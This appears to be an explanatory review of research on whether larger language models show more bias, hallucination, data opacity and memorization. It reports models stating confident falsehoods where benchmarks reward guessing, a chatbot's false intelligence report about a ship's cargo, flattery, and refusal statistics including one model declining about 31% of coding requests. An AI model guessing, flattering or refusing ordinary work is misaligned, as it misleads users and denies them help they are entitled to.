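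They also tested how well the models predicted tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English. Every model did worse on African American English. Larger models predicted both better, but by about the same amount, so the gap remained. This gap can do harm even when a model produces nothing insulting, because a model that predicts someone's dialect badly may also serve that person badly.

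Gopher has over 6,000 times as many parameters as the smallest model in its family, but that increase did not remove the stereotypes. For base models, then, the critics were right that scale does not solve the problem, and Goldberg was right that small models have it too. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a review of over 250 studies of English-language models, almost all without post-training, also found that social biases persisted in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

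### Correcting the largest models

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI tried to change GPT-3's behaviour with very little text. They wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. The answers came to at most about 27,000 words, whereas GPT-3 was first trained on 300 billion tokens.

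They then trained versions of GPT-3 from 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these 80 answers and, for comparison, trained other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The largest base model had the highest average toxicity of the base models, but the largest model trained on the answers had the lowest in its group. The copies trained on books and Wikipedia came in between. People who did not know which model had written an answer also rated the models trained on the answers as closer to the intended values, and increasingly so as size grew. On most tests of ability, the largest of these models stayed within one percentage point of the original.

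This supports both the optimists' claim that larger models are easier to correct and the critics' recommendation to choose text carefully. But the test was narrow, with five questions in each of eight subject areas. All the questions were aimed at known weaknesses, which may be why the largest base model looks worse here than in Gopher's unprompted test. The correction also introduced new biases. When Solaiman and Dennison collected the words that models used most often to describe women, the base models produced a slur and body parts, while the corrected models produced "Independent" but also "Tomboy".

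Anthropic's red-teaming study had found that only models trained on human feedback became harder to provoke as they grew. The company next tested whether such models would avoid prejudice when asked to. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same human feedback. One test used questions that cannot be answered from the information given, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. For instance, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi with an app, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. A bias score of 1 means that a model always gives the stereotyped answer, −1 that it always gives the opposite one, and 0 that it leans neither way.

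Without further instructions, the bias score stayed near 0 in models with fewer than 22 billion parameters but rose to about 0.20 in larger ones, so post-training alone had not stopped bias from growing with size. The small models' low scores may not mean they were less biased, because a model that guesses at random also scores near 0. Adding one sentence that asked for an unbiased answer lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score by about 43%, and asking the model to first think through how to avoid stereotypes lowered the score by about 84%. From 0.20, those reductions would leave scores of about 0.11 and 0.03.

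The paper concludes that this ability appears at around 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that, so the threshold may reflect the training methods of the time.

In a second test, researchers asked the model whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and changed only the student's race. Without instructions, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. When told to ignore race and reason about fairness, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. The result also depended on how long Anthropic chose to train the model on human feedback. With the instruction but no reasoning, the gap went from 15 points against Black students after 50 steps of training to 10 points in their favour after 1,000, crossing zero at around 600.

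A third test bears on Goldberg's objection that the critics had assumed one view of how models should behave. Ganguli and colleagues asked the models to fill in pronouns for people in 60 occupations. Without instructions, the models' use of female pronouns had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real share of women in each job, at every model size. On request, the largest model could produce pronouns that matched employment statistics almost exactly or were completely unrelated to them. Developers of a large model therefore don't have to choose between describing the world as it is and as someone thinks it should be. But most people who ask a chatbot a question won't specify either, so in practice they get the developer's default.

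### Prejudice that never mentions race

All of these tests name the group or present openly abusive text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models when the only clue to a person's group was how they wrote. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

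The researchers gave a model a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and a version in standard American English ("I am so happy..."), and asked what the writer of each was like. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with matching meanings and 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. They tested 12 models from five families: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

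GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", when asked directly about African Americans, but their strongest associations were all negative when they were given only text in African American English. Other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English cannot explain the results.

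The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. Among defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these percentages are weak evidence about real sentences. The finding about jobs is closer to real use, because some employers already used software to analyse applicants' social media posts.

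Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting African American English and showed less open prejudice against African Americans, but more hidden prejudice against speakers of the dialect. This is the clearest case of a prejudice that grew with size, although the evidence for the largest size class is limited because it contained only one model. In the smaller classes, they could compare versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 that differed only in size.

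To measure the effect of training with human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which lacked it, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. That of the hidden stereotypes rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not statistically significant. This comparison shows that the training failed to reduce hidden prejudice, but it does not support the paper's warning that models trained with human feedback have stronger hidden prejudice.

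These results are a serious problem for the optimists' account of correction. A company that tested only for open prejudice would have seen steady improvement as its models grew, and could have concluded that racism was nearly solved. Hofmann and colleagues argued that the feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If so, the failure comes from what developers chose to teach, and better examples might correct it, but the researchers did not test this.

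### Value lock

Hofmann and colleagues took their adjectives from studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans which traits they associated with various groups. The models' hidden stereotypes agreed most with the 1933 answers and hardly at all with the 2012 answers, while their open stereotypes were closest to the 2012 answers. This looks at first like an extreme case of value lock, in which a model preserves old attitudes because its training text is out of date.

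But little of that text can have come from the 1930s. Dodge and colleagues took a million pages from C4, which comes from an April 2019 crawl, and checked when the Internet Archive had first recorded each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages the Archive had recorded dated from 2011 to 2019, and some of the rest were ten or twenty years old. The old stereotypes must have survived mainly in recent writing, such as the mock African American English that people use as a joke.

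"Value lock" therefore refers to two separate problems. One is that society changes after a model's training ends. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. OpenAI lists 13 base models since GPT-3.5, which suggests that cost has hindered the richest companies less than Bender and colleagues expected. Current models can also search the web for recent events. This mostly answers the worry about outdated facts and vocabulary.

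The other problem, which retraining does not solve, is that newly collected text still contains old attitudes. A new crawl will pick up Wikipedia's rewritten articles about police shootings, but also older text that is still online. Bender and colleagues added that some changes are never recorded accurately. News outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests and report dramatic or violent ones, so even a model trained on last week's news could misrepresent a movement.

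Rae and colleagues thought developers should deal with such harms mostly after the initial training, when they can correct mistakes quickly and adapt a model to its purpose. A chatbot should avoid insults, for example, while a translation program may need to reproduce them. But they conceded that if later correction fails, a mistake remains until the next base model. The dialect results are worse, because the prejudice remained both after later correction and in the newer models that Hofmann and colleagues tested.

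### What an audit can miss

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that no audit could find every bias, partly because the measuring tools are themselves biased. Perspective API, one such tool, tends to give higher toxicity scores to African American English and to harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". A model could therefore lower its toxicity score partly by avoiding any mention of gay people, which would itself be a harm. Perspective API is also less reliable on model output, which is what these studies use it to score. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, they agreed with it on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs.

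Audits also miss prejudice against groups they do not test for. Most audits began with categories that American law protects, such as race and gender. The multiple-choice test that Ganguli and colleagues used covers nine kinds of bias but not caste, so it does not measure a prejudice that matters to hundreds of millions of people in India. Their models showed less bias about gender, race and sexual orientation than about age, disability, nationality, appearance, religion and social class. They guessed that this was because people probing the models during training target the first three more often. If they were right, post-training reduced the prejudices that testers thought of more than it reduced others. The dialect study fits this explanation, since researchers had checked language models for open racism for years before anyone measured hidden racism.

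These studies also don't show whether models of the same period behaved better or worse in other languages, such as Hindi or Arabic. Chang and Bergen limited their survey to English, and DeepMind trained the Gopher models on English text. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that their method would work in other languages if the model's training data included enough about what speakers of those languages consider harmful, but they tested only American English.

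Even after a thorough audit, people still have to decide what a model ought to write. Rae and colleagues found that Gopher often used words such as "flee" and "escape" when writing about Syria. Forcing it to write as cheerfully about Syria as about other countries would have removed the measured bias, but also the references to the war. Bender and colleagues gave the example of sexual harassment online, which men and women judge differently, so anyone building a program to detect it has to choose whose judgment to follow.

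On its own, the argument from incomplete audits would also count against small models and human employers, since nobody can show that they are free of every possible prejudice either. It is a stronger objection to large models because a company can use one model for hiring, medical advice and translation in dozens of countries, and the people it could wrong differ from one use and country to the next.

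## Do larger models state fewer falsehoods?

Larger models know more facts than smaller ones, so they often state fewer falsehoods. But they are not consistently better at admitting when they don't know something. How often models hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods as if they were facts, seems to depend at least as much on how developers train and test them as on their size.

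Critics trace the problem to prediction itself, because a system trained to predict text isn't trained to make that text true. In an interview carried by 东方财富网, Gebru said that a false intelligence report about a ship had nearly led two countries to war. She also holds that nobody can count on a chatbot's output. Researchers can test that claim about reliability, whether or not they accept her argument about meaning, by counting how often models are wrong and how often they instead respond that they don't know.

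### The false report about a Chinese ship

Gebru's example comes from a CNN story of 18 September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The story describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

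*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's reporting, based on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write this up in the usual format of an intelligence report, which apparently made it look like conventional intelligence work. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

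The version in Gebru's interview goes further. Her interviewer described an ordinary merchant ship, but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment.

*Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. In their letter, the senators call the error a "potential AI-hallucination", but the material they released does not independently establish what happened. They also cite reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data during a strike on Minab, in Iran. That would be a different fault from hallucination, because the system would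 have used old data rather than invented something.

If CNN's sources are right, the ship case shows how far a false statement can spread once it looks official. But a single error cannot show how often the chatbot was wrong, or whether a larger one would have done better.

### When larger models repeated more myths

Some early evidence suggested that models became less truthful as they grew. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question asks what to take for a viral infection. The true answer is rest and fluids, and the false ones include a full course of antibiotics. They found that larger models were more likely to favour the misconception.

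Better prediction can lead a model to repeat more misconceptions, because the training text contains them. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the largest GPT-3, however, because Lin and colleagues had first tried many of the questions on it and discarded most of those it answered correctly.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, was a contest to find other tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In one winning task, the model had to write a famous quotation but end it with a particular word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that has memorized the saying tends to write "fonder" instead. Most of the winning tasks tested whether models could follow unusual instructions or reason correctly, so the results are only indirect evidence about factual errors.

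Some of these trends reversed in larger models. Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on eleven of the prize's tasks. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, and kept falling on only four. A decline among small models therefore does not reliably predict the performance of much larger ones.

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked at the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. They tested eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and all trained on the same text. For each model, they tested copies saved at eight points in training, between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, larger models did worse, all the models tended to get worse as training continued, and the larger ones got worse faster.

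Nobody had chosen the questions to make Pythia fail, so this is better evidence of inverse scaling than the original GPT-3 result. Four of the other eleven tasks showed a similar pattern. But Michaelov and Bergen had picked tasks already known for inverse scaling, and Pythia's models are base models that are small by today's standards. More generally, they found that performance can be unstable. On a task that required copying a text without correcting its mistakes, the 12-billion-parameter model was among the best until its score dropped late in training. They advised people who rely on a model to retest it after every update, even if its average performance has improved.

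A model can also state more falsehoods because it attempts more questions. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that early models often avoided a question, while larger models with more post-training tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead. For example, an early model might answer 30 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and avoid the other 50. If its successor answers 60 correctly and 35 wrongly, and avoids 5, it gives twice as many correct answers and is slightly more accurate when it answers, but it also states 75% more falsehoods.

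The models Zhou and colleagues compared differed in both size and post-training, so the study doesn't show that size alone is to blame. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations also snowball faster in bigger models, with one false statement leading to more.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

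Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from everybody else's. Suppose a model's training text contains many statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates from this share that roughly 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the text never gives. Asked about one of those people, the model can only guess among 365 dates.

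The model could say "I don't know", but a base model learns to say this only as often as its training text does. Training also makes its probabilities roughly calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues use a weaker form of calibration and show that a base model without it could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities, so training tends to correct the problem.

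For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject comes up only once, W is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 0.20, W = 364, N = 100 million and perfect calibration, the bound is

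0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

so the model will get at least 18% of such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20%, which means the bound is close to the best possible. It is much weaker for small datasets. With a million statements it guarantees an error rate of only about 8%.

The result holds for any learning method, so it applies however many parameters a model has. More text helps if it repeats facts that were previously rare, but it also introduces new people who are mentioned only once. Kalai had already derived a similar bound with Santosh Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later paper extends it to models that answer questions and can decline to answer.

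The bound covers only some kinds of falsehood. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many places. Errors copied from the training text, such as common misconceptions, have a different cause, and post-training already reduces them. Miscounting is another kind of error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from the same base model to reason at length and has no extra parameters, counts letters reliably by spelling out the word.

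### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess on those nine has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One says "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets 3 right and scores 73. The second model ranks higher, although it stated 27 falsehoods and the first stated none.

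Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline. Under this rule the honest model in the example still scores 70, while the guesser falls to 73 − 27 × 3 = −8.

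Hallucination is therefore intrinsic to prediction only in a limited sense. A well-calibrated base model must get some rare facts wrong, however large it is, but Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable "only for base models". They point out that a program could answer questions using a stored list and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Although it would make a poor chatbot, such a program shows that a system can avoid falsehoods by refusing to answer. But according to other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

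Hallucination is not intrinsic to scoring either, because people can change the scoring rules. A reward that depends on whether answers are true, and that penalizes confident errors, would give models some of the stake in truth that critics say they lack. Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests is plausible, but it rests on incentives, and they did not train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules to measure the difference. Companies may also have a commercial reason to let models keep guessing, if customers prefer a chatbot that always answers. In that case the harm would come partly from the institutions that build the models.

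### Knowing more without guessing less

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures knowledge and guessing separately, using factual questions from many fields. Among models with public parameters, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two fairly small NVIDIA models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, scored better overall than some models of similar or larger size.

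The hallucination rate in this test is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, not how often it is wrong overall. Suppose a small model answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly and a large one answers 500, and both have a hallucination rate of 80%. The small model gives 640 wrong answers (80% of 800) and the large one gives 400 (80% of 500). The large model is no more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly, but it states fewer falsehoods because there are fewer such questions. People may then ask it harder questions, which would offset part of the gain.

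Tests with trick questions isolate the guessing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked models to write code that nobody can write properly. Some requests were for things that computer science has proved impossible. Others involved plausible names for things that don't exist, such as a software package that nobody has published. The study includes two OpenAI models, gpt-oss, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters and share a training recipe. These are the shares of requests on which models hallucinated:

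| Request | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Largest models | Smaller gpt-oss | Larger gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 32% | 30% | 26% |
| Plausible invented name | 88% | 61% | 79% | 80% |

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks, where general knowledge of computer science helps. They improved far less with invented names, and even the largest models went along with 85% of requests that involved nonexistent packages for two common programming languages. The groups also mix models from different companies, so training may explain some of the improvement. The gpt-oss pair is a fairer comparison, and both models hallucinated on 46% of all requests despite a sixfold difference in size. A single pair can't establish a general rule, but one would expect this result if guessing depends mainly on training.

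Invented package names are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish harmful software under a name that models often make up. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 responses from each of five models and counted the package names in them that did not exist. The share ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in an earlier study from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The gap between models had narrowed since then, but the lowest rate had not improved.

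Haiku 4.5 invented significantly fewer packages than Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic sells Haiku as the smaller model. This is weak evidence about scale because the two come from different releases and Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes.

Refusals can change the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented package names but the lowest share of responses containing one, at 2.15%, because it refused 31.51% of the requests. If none of the refusals contained an invented package, about 3.1% of its other responses did. A company could truthfully report either figure, but a user who needs the code would also care about the refusals. Stronger models than these five were on sale by the end of 2026, so the figures don't show the limit of what the technology can do.

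Even older models could guess much less when told to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which hallucinated on 30% to 50% of items without special instructions. Telling them to abstain when they lacked support for an answer reduced this rate to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo and to zero for the other two, but those two also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. A separate filter that blocked unsupported answers did not wrongly block any, but on its own it lowered the hallucination rate only to 18–24%.

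These results support the optimists' view that more capable models are easier to correct. When the researchers gave the models TruthfulQA questions with no documents to support an answer, GPT-3.5-turbo obeyed the instruction to abstain 62% of the time. GPT-4o obeyed it every time, but so did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A model that abstains from every question states nothing false, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how to treat a viral infection.

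### Search and tools

A model that can look up a birthday does not need to have seen it in training. This weakens the connection between rare facts and errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. But they warn that search does not prevent every error. A model trained to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing, and searching the web does not help a model count the letters in a word.

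Models can also invent answers when given the right documents, and supplying more text in the hope that it contains the answer can make this more common. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models collections of documents and asked about things that did not exist and were not mentioned in them. Most models made up more answers as the collection grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Granite-4-Tiny, a small model, invented an answer 96.3% of the time at 128,000 tokens.

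Tools work best when they can settle whether a claim is true. A program can look up every package name in the official registry before installing anything, which would catch a name that nobody has registered, though not one that an attacker registered first. Lean checks proofs by rejecting any step that doesn't follow. No registry lists the true contents of every ship, and in the CNN case the chatbot had real intelligence to work from and still reached a false conclusion. People most need to check the claims that no program can check.

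### Do people check less as errors get rarer?

Bender and colleagues feared that people would trust fluent text without good reason. People were already relying on it too much in 2023, when a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that contained invented cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that the lawyers had believed the cases were real.

Defense One (2026) describes more recent evidence. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results or using their own judgement. Users relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' flattery gives people false confidence in what they already believe. These findings are about the effects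 of using the models, so they don't show whether greater accuracy itself makes people careless. To test that, researchers would need to vary the error rate and measure how much people check.

Less checking could cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of its answers and its users catch nine errors out of ten, so 1% of the answers are unnoticed errors. A better model is wrong in only 2%, but its users trust it and catch only one error in ten. Now 1.8% of the answers are unnoticed errors, nearly twice as many as before. This result depends on the first model's users being very careful. If they had caught only half the errors, 5% of the answers would have been unnoticed errors, and the better model would be an improvement even if nobody checked it.

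More accurate models also attract more use, so the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. People also start to use them for decisions where one mistake can do serious harm. An intelligence analyst would probably not have asked GPT-2 about a ship's cargo. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and that they have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Whether anyone checks a report before aircraft take off therefore depends on the unit that receives it.

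## Can anyone know what a very large training set contains, and does it leak out?

Nobody can read all of a modern training set. A computer can search one, but only if the developer provides the text, and most leading companies disclose little about theirs. Models still reproduce some of the text because they memorize parts of it. Memorization is the clearest case of a harm that grows with the number of parameters, though developers can reduce it considerably by removing repeated text. Courts have begun to rule on whether memorization makes the model itself an unlawful copy.

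### Documentation debt

Bender and colleagues took the idea of documentation debt from software, where programmers who don't explain their code save time at first but make the code harder to maintain later. A dataset has documentation debt once it is too large to document afterwards, so they wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document thoroughly within their budget. They argued that documentation lets people hold someone accountable for the data. Without it, researchers cannot trace known problems to their source or look for unnoticed ones.

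Suppose a researcher needs half an hour per website to record who runs it, who writes for it and on what terms others may use the text. A company that pays for 10,000 hours of this work, and uses only the websites it has documented, can use 20,000. A single release of Common Crawl covers tens of millions of websites, and documenting 40 million would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for 10,000 people.

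How much the rule restricts depends heavily on what counts as thorough documentation. A program could easily record the address, language and date of every page in a crawl, and a developer could call that documentation. Bender and colleagues wanted much more. They cited archivists' collection methods as an example of the resources the work deserves, and they wanted developers to choose what to include instead of taking everything and removing the worst of it later. By that standard, the rule would have prohibited GPT-3 as well as its successors.

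### What reading and sampling can find

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so that is about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need the following times to read different training texts once:

| Training text | Approximate words | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (16 GB) | 3 billion | 100 |
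| GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | 225 billion | 7,500 |
| Llama 3 (15 trillion tokens) | 11 trillion | 375,000 |

BERT's text was already too much for a small team to read, so developers were training models on unread data before they built the ones that critics considered too big. This supports Goldberg's view that small models have the same problem, though a hundred people could have read BERT's text in a year.

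The obvious alternative is to read a random sample. If a share p of the documents has some harmful feature, the chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Sampling works well for common problems. Hateful captions made up about 0.3% of the LAION image collections that Birhane and colleagues audited, so a sample of 100,000 captions should contain about 300 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 0.03 percentage points.

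Sampling is much less useful for finding rare problems. Suppose researchers sample 100,000 documents from a collection of 10 billion and find no instructions for making a certain poison. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 documents contain such instructions, but the full collection could still have nearly 300,000 of them.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of links to images with captions, contained images of child sexual abuse. Developers had already used it to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the images came from many sources, including mainstream social media sites. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images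 Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organizations validated 1,008.

Fortune (2023) reports that David Thiel, who led the investigation, began it after another researcher alerted him to worrying keywords in the image descriptions. Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so the researchers didn't have to view the images themselves. They reported the matches to child protection organizations in the United States and Canada.

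A random sample would probably have missed all of this. LAION-5B has about 5.85 billion entries, so the suspected items made up about one in 1.8 million. A sample of 100,000 would have had about a 5% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, someone would have had to inspect about 5.4 million images.

The case supports the critics, because LAION published the collection, and others trained models on it, before anyone found the images. LAION took its datasets down, but the Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the images. Removing a link from the list does not alter copies already downloaded or models already trained. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION later put the collection back online with thousands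 of links removed.

It also supports the reply that computers can check a dataset too large for people to read. Known abuse images have digital fingerprints, and LAION could have compared its collection with them before release. But this method finds only images that have already been listed, so the true number may have been higher. Thiel's team could run the check only because LAION had published its links. According to Fortune, the team scanned no other dataset for the report.

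### Searching text by machine

Researchers have since built tools to search very large text collections. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced one in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) and used it to examine ten collections totalling more than 35 terabytes. They found that about half the documents in one collection, RedPajama, were duplicates. Infini-gram, released in 2024, can count how often any string of words occurs in trillions of tokens, usually in a fraction of a second. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the training text of its OLMo models, released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in that text that match parts of a model's answer word for word.

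These tools answer much of the complaint that a large collection is impossible to document after it has been assembled. Dodge and colleagues showed this for C4 by measuring whose writing Google's word list had removed. Bender and colleagues themselves cited an early search of GPT-2's training text that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums.

A search works best when someone knows what to look for. A woman can check whether her phone number is in the collection by typing it in. Nobody can list every sentence that expresses contempt for a low caste, so researchers have to train a program to recognize them, and it will make mistakes. Suppose one document in a million is harmful in a collection of 10 billion. A program that judges 99% of both harmful and harmless documents correctly will find 9,900 of the 10,000 harmful ones. It will also flag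 about 100 million harmless ones, so only about one flagged document in 10,000 will be harmful. Someone then has to read the flagged documents or discard them all, and discarding them will do the most harm to the groups whose writing the program misjudges.

Searching the text also doesn't show whether its writers agreed to its use, or which writers the crawler never reached. A word-for-word match between a model's output and a document doesn't prove that the model learned the statement from that document, since thousands of others may state the same fact in different words.

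None of these tools helps when a developer keeps the text secret. As Bender and colleagues noted, outsiders could examine GPT-2's training text but not GPT-3's. People studying a secret collection have to guess its contents from similar public ones or from what the model writes, and neither method can show that something is absent from it.

### How much do developers disclose?

Companies have become less open about their data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford researchers and their colleagues scored companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

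Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several of its 100 criteria stricter and scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but 40 is a low score under any reasonable criteria. Stanford HAI also reports large differences between companies, with the best group scoring around 75, the worst around 15, and IBM 95, the highest score in the index's history. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a commercial choice. Companies have reasons for it, since a list of sources helps competitors and gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit.

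The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, they must name the large public datasets they used and list the websites from which they scraped the most text. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply since August 2026.

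A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires developers to post a general description of their training datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted works or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

Even if developers complied fully with both laws, most questions about what the training data contains would remain open. Neither law requires developers to publish the text or let outsiders search it. A newspaper could learn that a company had scraped its website, but a private person could not find out whether the text included their old address. The laws give the public a partial record of where data came from, which helps with accountability but would not have revealed the images in LAION-5B.

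### Why larger models memorize more

Personal details and copyrighted works in a training set can do harm if a model reproduces them. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how often this happens in models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection. They gave each model part of a passage from the Pile and counted the passage as memorized if the model continued it word for word.

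The share of memorized passages rose by about 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The largest model had 48 times as many parameters as the smallest, which implies a difference of about 32 points between them. The researchers deliberately included a lot of repeated text in their test, so the rise for ordinary text is smaller. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, far above the 0.00000015% that an earlier study had demonstrated for GPT-2.

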